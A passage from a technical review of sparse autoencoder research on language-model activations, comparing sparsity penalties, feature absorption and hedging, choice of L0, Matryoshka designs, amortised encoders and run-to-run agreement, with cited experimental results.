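On the Pythia activations, the log penalty needed 20 more active latents than L1 for an error only 2% lower. In theory, it should do better than L1 with a known dictionary and a good search, so training probably explains the poor result. TopK did best of the three on real data. On the artificial data, though, it used up to ten latents for a four-dimensional subspace even with k set to 4, because different inputs activated different sets of four. The paper's own design, which adds learned noise to the latents during training, beat all three.

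A new design can score better for reasons other than its penalty. In *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small with the h/(h + ε) penalty had a slightly lower L0 than an L1 reference model (13.8 against 14.6) and a 30% lower reconstruction error. But the new objective also included a term that discouraged latents from firing too rarely, and the number of dead latents fell from 3,777 to 94. Without that term, at least half of the latents died and the error was a few times higher. Adding the term to L1 gave an error similar to the new model's, but L0 was about twice as high. The new penalty therefore improved sparsity, but much of the gain in reconstruction came from keeping latents alive.

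Brzozowski and Chung's results also show that reconstruction can improve without a change to the penalty. They require the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be 1. Under the protocol of SAEBench, a shared set of tests for SAEs, this constraint improved reconstruction for L1 autoencoders at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tested. It also helped TopK and BatchTopK when few latents were active.

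One SAEBench test trains a classifier to predict, say, a person's profession from the latents, using data where profession correlates with gender. The test then switches off the latents that encode gender and measures accuracy on balanced data. With the penalty unchanged, the constraint raised the score at every sparsity level on Pythia 160M. On Gemma 2 2B, it did so only when L0 was above about 110.

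### Do the new designs find different features?

Good reconstruction is weak evidence about features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly with a latent for every possible direction, but would reveal no structure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise cite Anthropic's note on tanh as an example of why L0 and the effect on a model's predictions don't fully measure quality.

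Human raters have found little difference between designs. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and no design rated clearly higher than the others. In the earlier comparison of Gated SAEs with L1, the Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Such studies test whether the latents in a dictionary make sense to people, so they can't detect features that the dictionary lacks.

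JumpReLU and TopK SAEs produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary.

Board games allow a more direct test. Karvonen and colleagues found that standard autoencoders with p-annealing did about as well as Gated SAEs on the chess score from the first section and on the same score for Othello, and that both beat autoencoders with a constant L1 penalty. In some cases, though, the Gated SAEs preserved the network's predictions better despite similar board scores. Conversely, dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, but the larger ones captured more of the board.

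Quaisley, in *Research Report*, tested autoencoders on 180 facts about an Othello board, such as "this square is empty", and counted a fact as found if at least one latent could identify it reliably. An L1 autoencoder found 29, TopK found 34, and a smooth approximation to L0 found 38. A leaky version of TopK, which reduces the weaker activations instead of removing them, found the most, 45. Quaisley tuned the settings partly by intuition and doesn't regard the results as strong evidence against L1. The comparison also wasn't at equal sparsity, since almost a third of activations were above 1 in the autoencoder with the approximate L0 penalty. And one can't tell from the totals whether the 38 facts include the 29 that L1 found.

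The most detailed recent comparison with human labels covers image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched groups of up to three latents to labelled properties, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. They then edited images to change one property and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries at once.

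For bird images, the match between TopK latents and labels improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many latents that appeared to match labels in large TopK dictionaries were therefore probably tracking something that merely occurs together with the labelled property. JumpReLU's response to edits stayed fairly stable as the dictionary grew. This difference is good evidence that the selection rule affects which concepts the latents track, although JumpReLU did not have the same fixed L0 as the other designs. On images of everyday scenes, however, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, with JumpReLU declining last and least, and Matryoshka scored lowest overall.

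Synthetic data can show larger differences. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues where features fired at unequal frequencies, TopK recovered several times as many features as the other designs.

For language models, one can at least check whether two dictionaries contain similar directions. In the comments on the GPT-2 Small forum experiment, its author compared one of the new autoencoders with the L1 reference model, both with 24,576 latents. Only 10% of the new latents matched an L1 latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 32% matched one above 0.8. The median best match was 0.686. These matches are far too close to be chance, since the best match among that many random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be about 0.16.

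Much of the mismatch between the features found with L1 and those found with the new penalty may have nothing to do with the penalty. The author saw roughly the same level of agreement between two autoencoders that both used the new penalty, and Brzozowski and Chung note that SAEs often learn different dictionaries when only the random starting point changes. A commenter suggested measuring how much two L1 autoencoders disagree with each other as a baseline.

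## What happens when features occur together and the code is forced to be too sparse?

The designs in the previous section measure sparsity differently, but they all favour codes with few active latents. If two features often occur together, a dictionary can make the code sparser by using a single latent for their combination. The original features may then have no latents that track them reliably.

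### Absorption

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two features with perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. The specific feature implies the general one, so the word "short" activates both, while "sun" activates only "starts with S". One dictionary could have a latent for each feature. Another could keep the latent for "starts with S" but replace the one for "short" with a merged latent that points halfway between the two directions.

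| Input | Dictionary | Active latents (L0) | Sum of strengths (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | either | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | separate latents | 2 | 2 |
| "short" | merged latent | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the merged one has a lower penalty under both L0 and L1. Penalties that level off, such as MCP, act like L0 here as long as the strengths are in the range where the penalty is flat. Removing shrinkage therefore doesn't remove the incentive to merge. Merging even reduces the penalty by a larger percentage, 50% under L0 compared with 29% under L1.

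*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption. The merged latent has absorbed the general feature, and the latent for "starts with S" stays off for "short". A standard encoder can produce this pattern exactly. If the general latent's encoder direction is the general feature's direction minus the specific feature's, the latent's input is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

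Chanin and colleagues first showed absorption in small SAEs trained on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), the general feature's latent switched off when the specific feature was present.

Less tidy data led to partial absorption. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 alongside the specific feature. This weak activation corrected for variation that a merged latent can't express. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

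Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 features with k set to 2, slightly below the average of about 2.14 active features that the firing probabilities imply. This shortfall matters because a fixed k encourages merging only if it is too small for the features present, whereas a sparsity penalty always favors using fewer latents.

### Measuring absorption in language models

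Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a feature with known correct answers, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier on the model's activations, and found the latents that best detected that letter. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents.

For each such token, they estimated how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted the token as a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's.

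In one real example, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a latent that looks like a good detector of words starting with S. It stays off for "short", and a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar as the main latent's to the direction of a probe for "starts with S", but that latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the feature. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but this effect disappeared when the part of its direction along the probe's was removed first. This is strong evidence that the latent was carrying the general feature.

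*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope and L1 and TopK autoencoders on smaller models. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The paper's measure probably undercounts it, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the general feature or where the main latent fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025) instead uses a graded score: the share of the feature's representation that comes from absorbing latents.

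In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. This can be harmless. In another Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", which together cover the letter well. Absorption is a troublesome form of splitting because the general latent still exists and seems easy to interpret, but it has exceptions that someone looking at its strongest activations would not notice.

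A sparsity penalty can also produce latents for combinations of uncorrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and lower the penalty by using only one active latent at a time.

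### Hedging

A different error occurs when the dictionary has no latent left for the second feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this error with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. In one test, the general feature occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with the specific feature on 5%.

Ideally, the latent would point along the general feature and ignore the other. But tilting it slightly towards the specific feature reduces the error on the 5% of inputs that contain both by more than it raises the error on the rest. If a is the frequency of the general feature alone and b is the frequency of both together, the tilt θ that minimises the average squared error satisfies

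tan 2θ = 2b/a.

Here the best tilt is 13°, so the latent contains about 0.24 times as much of the specific feature as of the general one. This reduces the average squared error by 24%. The trained autoencoder ended up with about a quarter, close to this prediction.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and whether an L1 penalty counteracts it depends on how the features occur together:

| How the second feature occurs | What the latent mixes in | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
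|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | Nothing | Not needed |
| Only with the first | A positive amount | No |
| More often with the first, but also alone | A positive amount | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Less often with the first | A negative amount | No |

L1 helps in the third case because the mixed latent would also fire when the second feature occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. In the second case, the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it mixes the features, so mixing doesn't add to the penalty in this way. In the first case, the decoder's offset b learned the average contribution of the missing feature, so there was no benefit to including that feature in the latent.

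To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both the enlarged version and the original for comparison. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that a new latent represents. In one example, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages mainly changed an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link them.

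On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Hedging was also worse in BatchTopK autoencoders than in those with the older L1 penalty, possibly because L1 discourages some mixing of positively correlated features.

### When L0 is too low

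A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix them if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each acquired some of the shared feature's direction, but none of each other's. When the correlation was negative, they acquired a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, there was no mixing.

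A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with randomly generated correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also set to 11, it again recovered every feature. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. At 5, every latent was affected, and those for frequent features were damaged more than those for rare ones.

With L0 fixed at 5, the wrong dictionary still reconstructed the data better than an autoencoder built from the true features, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as in many of the comparisons in the previous section, would therefore choose the wrong one.

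Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a latent can mix features even with only two perpendicular features, two latents and an L0 of 1. In their numerical example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, and both occur together on another 40%. If each latent matches one feature, the average squared error is 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a suitable mixture of the two features reduces the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and another for the two combined reduces it to zero. This second dictionary is an example of absorption, so the same restriction on L0 can lead to either mixing or absorption.

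A more general theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. If latent i is sometimes active while feature j is present but its latent has missed the cut, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε changes the average squared error by about

−2ε·P·E[mᵢmⱼ],

where P is the probability of this situation and E[mᵢmⱼ] is the average product of the two strengths when it occurs. The errors that the tilt causes on other inputs are proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. This may also explain why frequent features suffer most, since their latents are more often active when another feature misses the cut.

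According to this formula, even uncorrelated features should mix, and the mixing should always be positive. The experimental results were different, probably because the theorem assumes an autoencoder without offsets. As in the hedging experiments, a learned offset can supply a missing feature's average contribution. Tilting a latent then helps only if the missing feature is either more common or less common than average when the latent is active.

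If L0 starts too low, raising it later in training may not fix the features. In the 50-feature test, an autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. If several latents contain the same unwanted feature, their directions become more similar. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with that feature, they have a similarity of 0.04 with each other.

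When features are perpendicular, mixing a shared feature into several latents provably raises the measure above zero, its value for the correct dictionary. In the 50-feature test, the measure was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true with the features squeezed into 40 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average similarity began to rise sharply once L0 fell to around 200. The latents were also most useful for classification near this L0, in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that allows each classifier only a few latents. Most of the published autoencoders that the researchers surveyed have an L0 below 100.

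This is good evidence that many published autoencoders are too sparse, but it doesn't establish 200 as the right number. In one Gemma layer, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and its lowest point was in that range. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. It also relies on the assumption that correct directions are close to perpendicular, which may not hold for related concepts. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. For the 50-feature model, an autoencoder with only 25 latents had a best L0 near 7.6 instead of 11.

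Some results point to a lower L0. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, single latents detected letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though this varied by letter. Raising L0 could also make it harder to select the right latents. If the directions were random, the threshold given earlier for reliable selection with an L1 penalty would allow only about 105 active features, given 32,768 latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

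There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents on Gemma seemed to have become cleaner, while others seemed to mix more features. JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own cut-off. In the 50-feature test, the L0 of the JumpReLU autoencoders stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. This suggests that the exact setting can matter less for a penalty on activity than for a fixed budget.

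### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known remedy for absorption changes the reconstruction term instead of the penalty. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains several nested dictionaries together. The smallest might contain the first 2,048 latents, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors.

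In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If absorption keeps the "starts with S" latent off, the small dictionary reconstructs neither feature, and its error (half the squared distance) is 1. If the latent fires correctly, the error is ½. Absorption therefore increases the small dictionary's error, and this increase can outweigh the reduction in sparsity penalty in the full dictionary.

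On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka autoencoder needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. However, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

But the small dictionaries are narrow autoencoders, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the total error. Absorption subtracts specific features from the general latent's encoder direction and hedging adds them, so the two errors can partly cancel out. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, they cancelled out almost completely when the inner dictionary had a weight of 0.25. On Gemma, results on several measures were best when each dictionary's weight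 was about 0.75 times that of the next larger one. However, a single set of weights can't balance the errors for every feature.

Small improvements like this are hard to verify. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench. Two of them, which measure the effect of removing a concept's latents, could give lower scores to autoencoders that had trained for longer, so Matryoshka's advantage on these two tests, which Bussmann and colleagues also report, is weak evidence. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka variants using three random starts each, only seven of 34 measures clearly separated them, and four of those measured reconstruction. The audit didn't cover the absorption score, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.05 and 0.49.

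Synthetic data also support the Matryoshka design. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka latents matched the true features best among five designs, despite relatively poor reconstruction. However, the benchmark contains many hierarchies, which suit the design. Matryoshka also scored low on images of everyday scenes in Klotz and colleagues' study, so it may not be better everywhere.

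### Is there a correct set of features to find?

Calling a latent wrong assumes a correct set of features exists, which is true of synthetic data by construction but may not be true of a language model. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further, and they argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, Bussmann and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they must have contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others duplicated existing latents, so they made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced the ones they duplicated. The researchers reported that when they doubled a dictionary's size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts.

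To test whether latents can be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It often broke them into meaningful parts. For instance, it split a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

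These results are strong evidence against the idea that a large enough dictionary will eventually list a model's true features, but weaker evidence that no such features exist, because a sparsity penalty would encourage composite latents like "blue square" even if the network represented colour and shape separately. The second SAE has a sparsity objective too, so the parts it finds aren't necessarily the network's own units. Bussmann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of canonical units, think the training objective causes problems such as absorption and that better designs can fix them.

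Another proposal is to replace the count of active latents with description length, the amount of information needed to specify a code. Under this criterion, the larger dictionary of coloured shapes loses its advantage, because choosing one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, the same as choosing one of three colours and one of three shapes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied the idea to SAEs in 2024. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their method can only compare autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it can't determine the best L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

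Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that keep reappearing. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B seven times. After each round, they kept the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions and carried their encoder directions into the next round, where those directions were held fixed. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. Even these are not independent evidence of canonical features, because each round began with the encoder directions selected in the previous one and could not change them.

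## How much of the error comes from the encoder rather than the penalty?

Statistical theory describes the code that minimises the objective for a particular input. A sparse autoencoder's encoder estimates that code in a single pass, with the same weights for every input, instead of searching for it. The estimate can be wrong even when the penalty causes no error.

Researchers call this shortcut amortised inference and the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

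### Solving for one input at a time

The fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA) finds the best L1 code for a single input when the dictionary is fixed. It starts with every strength at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the input, which leaves the missing part r = x − Dh.
2. Measure how far r extends along each direction in the dictionary.
3. Add a fixed fraction η of each measurement to the matching strength.
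4. Subtract ηλ from every strength and set negative results to zero.

To guarantee convergence, η must be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. FISTA also uses momentum, taking each step from a point slightly further along in the direction of the last change.

FISTA's first round is much like what a ReLU encoder does. Later rounds measure only the part of the input that the active latents have not yet reconstructed, so a latent that looked active at first can switch off once others account for the input. A ReLU encoder runs only once, so it cannot make this correction.

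In the earlier example of three directions at 120° in a plane, with λ = 0.05, an encoder that measures x along each direction and subtracts λ returns 0.95 when one feature is active at strength 1. This is the best L1 code. But when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each halves the other's measurement, and the encoder returns 0.45 for each, half the 0.9 in the best L1 code. With η = 2/3 and no momentum, the repeated steps give 0.3, 0.5, 0.63, 0.72, approaching 0.9.

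Each feature in the pair loses 0.55 of its strength. The penalty causes 0.1 of that loss and the encoder causes 0.45. Someone who compared only the output with the true strengths might attribute the whole loss to shrinkage. Larger encoder weights would reduce the loss for the pair, but they would make the estimates too high for features that occur alone.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no choice of weights avoids this problem under superposition. If the encoder is right whenever a single feature is active, every other latent must receive zero or a negative number in that case. When two features are active, a linear encoder adds their contributions, so each of their latents receives its own correct strength plus whatever the other feature contributes, and the total is right only if that extra contribution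 is zero. If any two features can occur together, no feature may contribute to any latent but its own. That would require the activation vector to have at least as many dimensions as there are features, but under superposition it has fewer.

The theorem shows that a one-pass encoder can't recover every combination exactly. It doesn't apply to encoders with several layers. A one-pass encoder can still correctly recover the combinations that occur in training. In the example, suppose that features 1 and 2 sometimes occur together but feature 3 always occurs alone. Leaving the penalty aside, some encoder weights give the correct code for all of these inputs. With these weights, feature 3 contributes −1 to the latent for feature 1. If features 1 and 3 later occur together, that latent receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, even though feature 1 is present at full strength.

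### Replacing the encoder after training

One can measure the encoder's share of the error by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and solving for each code again. O'Neill and colleagues did this with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They matched latents to true features, correlated the strengths of each pair across inputs, and averaged the correlations. Correlation ignores scale, so it is largely insensitive to uniform shrinkage.

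Solving for each input's code separately gave better codes than the encoder did when the true dictionary was supplied. When the autoencoder had to learn its dictionary, solving for the codes with that learned dictionary scored about the same as using the encoder.

Choi and colleagues ran a larger test with between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions. On average, 60 features were active, each independently and with equal probability. The table shows how closely the learned directions matched the true ones (average cosine similarity) and how well the strengths correlated with the true strengths before and after 50 steps of FISTA:

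| Autoencoder | True directions | Match of directions | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| L1 | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| L1 | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| L1 | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
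| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

With 3,072 directions, the L1 autoencoder had learned an almost perfect dictionary. Solving for the codes again removed 85% of the shortfall in correlation and raised the share of variance explained from 66% to 89%, with slightly fewer active latents. Most of the error in the encoder's codes therefore came from the encoder rather than the dictionary. The TopK autoencoder, which trains without an L1 penalty, improved in the same way.

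With the largest dictionaries, solving again hardly helped because the learned directions were wrong. Random directions would score about 0.15 when matched against the true ones, so TopK had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, reached a similar conclusion by testing on new combinations of features. In their training data, one feature occurred with only half of the others, and in the test data it occurred with the other half. A classifier had to tell from the code whether that feature's strength was above 0.5. With the true dictionary, the classifier reached about 97% accuracy on FISTA's codes even with 10,000 features, so the task was solvable. Replacing the encoder with FISTA made no meaningful difference when the dictionary came from an autoencoder, and they conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

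### Training without a one-pass encoder

Errors in the dictionary may still come from the encoder, because the autoencoder learns its dictionary from the encoder's codes. Solving for the codes again after training can't correct those errors. A better test is to solve for each input's code throughout training.

When O'Neill and colleagues did so, both the codes and the directions matched the truth about 10% better than a standard autoencoder's. Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. For 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation with the true strengths reached about 0.98 with 1,000 training examples. The autoencoders did not reach that level even with more data. The autoencoders and the alternating method both used an L1 penalty, so the penalty can't explain why the autoencoders did worse on these small problems. But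 with 10,000 features, the alternating method's correlation fell to about 0.3.

Choi and colleagues were more successful with large dictionaries. Besides the solving and refitting described earlier, their method penalises latents that fire together and have very similar directions. They tested it at four dictionary sizes and four levels of inequality between firing frequencies. Here is the match of directions for 6,144 features:

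| Firing frequency, most to least common | L1 autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Solving and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every feature | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 39% to 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 100% to 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 100% to 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

At all four sizes, the L1 autoencoder found better directions than TopK when frequencies were equal or moderately unequal, and much worse ones when they were very unequal. The third method also uses L1 to select its latents and recovers nearly all the directions, so the last two rows can't be explained by L1 being unable to cope with rare features. Across all 16 settings, the third method's lowest match was 0.92 and its lowest correlation with the true strengths was 0.90.

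However, in the most unequal settings, its codes averaged 103 to 128 active latents when at most 60 features were active. False selections are expected from L1 here because, by the threshold given earlier for random directions, 768 dimensions allow reliable selection of only about 40 active features with dictionaries of this size. The high correlations suggest that most of the false activations were weak.

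The refit turns out to be essential in some cases. Choi and colleagues removed parts of their method in turn while training dictionaries of 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M:

| Version | Variance explained | Dead latents | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 69% | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 92% | 0 | 3,191 |
| With refitting and the similarity penalty | 93% | 0 | 0 |

Without the refit, they needed at least twice the λ to reach a similar L0, and most of the dictionary died. On activations from CLIP, an image model, no latents died even without the refit. An L1 penalty can therefore seriously damage the dictionary through the strengths it passes on, even if its selections are good enough. They did not repeat this comparison on the artificial data, so it is unclear how much each part contributed to the near-perfect recovery there.

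### Do these results apply to real models?

The artificial data suit L1-based methods because the features fire independently and their nearly random directions rarely overlap much. Feature strengths also vary little in Choi and colleagues' data, so their test includes rare features but hardly any weak ones. O'Neill and colleagues tried data in which the frequent features were also stronger. When the dictionary was unknown, the correlations fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, but that test can't separate the effect of rarity from that of weakness.

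None of these data sets contain hierarchies like "short" and "starts with S", so they can't show whether a better solver would prevent absorption. In principle it wouldn't, because a dictionary with a merged latent has a lower penalty than the correct one even if every code is optimal. The penalty also causes the loss of any perpendicular feature weaker than λ, which solving for the codes again can't recover.

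Evidence from language models is less direct. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small. One copy of GPT-4o described what each latent responds to, and another used the description to predict where it would fire. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and per-input solving. They suspect they trained the per-input version poorly. The larger encoder's score is evidence against the idea that only simple encoders find interpretable latents, but it doesn't show that the language model uses those latents.

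On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the codes to classify texts in eight data sets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with per-input solving, 94.6% with TopK, and 95.6% with the raw activations. In Choi and colleagues' tests on 113 language tasks, classifiers that used one to five latents did about as well with their method as with ordinary autoencoders. With the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, their method took about 11 times as long to train as an L1 autoencoder and almost 60 times as long to run.

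### Agreement between training runs

If two autoencoders differ only in their random starting points and learn different features, at least one of them must be wrong about any true set of features. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Choi and colleagues trained each design three times in 36 settings on two language models and two image models. They matched the latents from different runs and compared their directions and strengths:

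| Design | Similarity of directions | Correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Solving and refitting | 0.84 | 0.78 |

L1 and TopK are about equally reproducible, so replacing the penalty did little for agreement. Replacing the encoder and refitting the strengths did more.

Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence of correctness. In the artificial data, it correlated strongly with recovery of the truth (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths), but there were exceptions. With 6,144 features and the most unequal frequencies, an autoencoder that picks latents one at a time found directions with a similarity of 0.61 between runs but only 0.19 with the true directions. Its strengths hardly agreed between runs, which would have been a sign of the problem. Errors that lower the penalty could be harder to notice,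 because they may appear in every run.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls a design nearly identifiable if any two runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. It proves that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct the data equally well using different latents. In the earlier example in the plane, (1, 1) can be written as either d₁ + d₂ or 1.41 times d₃.

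The paper's remedy is a condition on the latents that appear in real codes. For any two codes that occur in the data, if the directions of their active latents are summed with any weights z, the squared length of the sum must differ from the squared length of z by at most a small fraction. Two different codes for the same input would violate this, because their difference is a nonzero z for which the sum is zero. Near-duplicate latents violate it too, because subtracting one's direction from the other's leaves almost nothing.

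The guarantee also requires that any two latents can appear in separate codes that share no latents. A correct dictionary with latents for "starts with S" and "short" fails this requirement, because every input that activates "short" also activates "starts with S". A dictionary with absorption can meet it, because its "starts with S" latent stays off for "short". For hierarchical features, the theorem may therefore guarantee agreement on the wrong dictionary but not on the correct one.

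## Why are rare features missed, and what part does the penalty play?

An L1 penalty has no built-in bias against rare features. We can show this by calculating how much the objective falls when a feature gets its own latent.

Suppose a feature has strength m, which is above λ, fires with frequency p, and has a direction perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary. Without a latent for it, each occurrence adds ½m² to the reconstruction error. With one, the code contains m − λ, which leaves an error of ½λ² and adds λ(m − λ) to the penalty, or λm − ½λ² in total. The difference is ½(m − λ)² per occurrence, so on average the objective falls by

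½p(m − λ)².

If the penalty is instead a fixed price μ for each active latent, as under L0, the gain is p(½m² − μ).

Under either penalty, a feature is worth representing only if its strength m exceeds a threshold, which is λ for L1 and √(2μ) for L0. The feature's frequency multiplies the gain from representing it but doesn't change the threshold. With unlimited latents, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would therefore still be worth a latent if it were strong enough.

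### Competition for latents

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training lowers the objective most by using them where the gain is largest. Compare a common, fairly weak feature with a rare, strong one:

| Feature | No penalty | L1, λ = 1 | L0, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, m = 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| p = 0.000001, m = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 |

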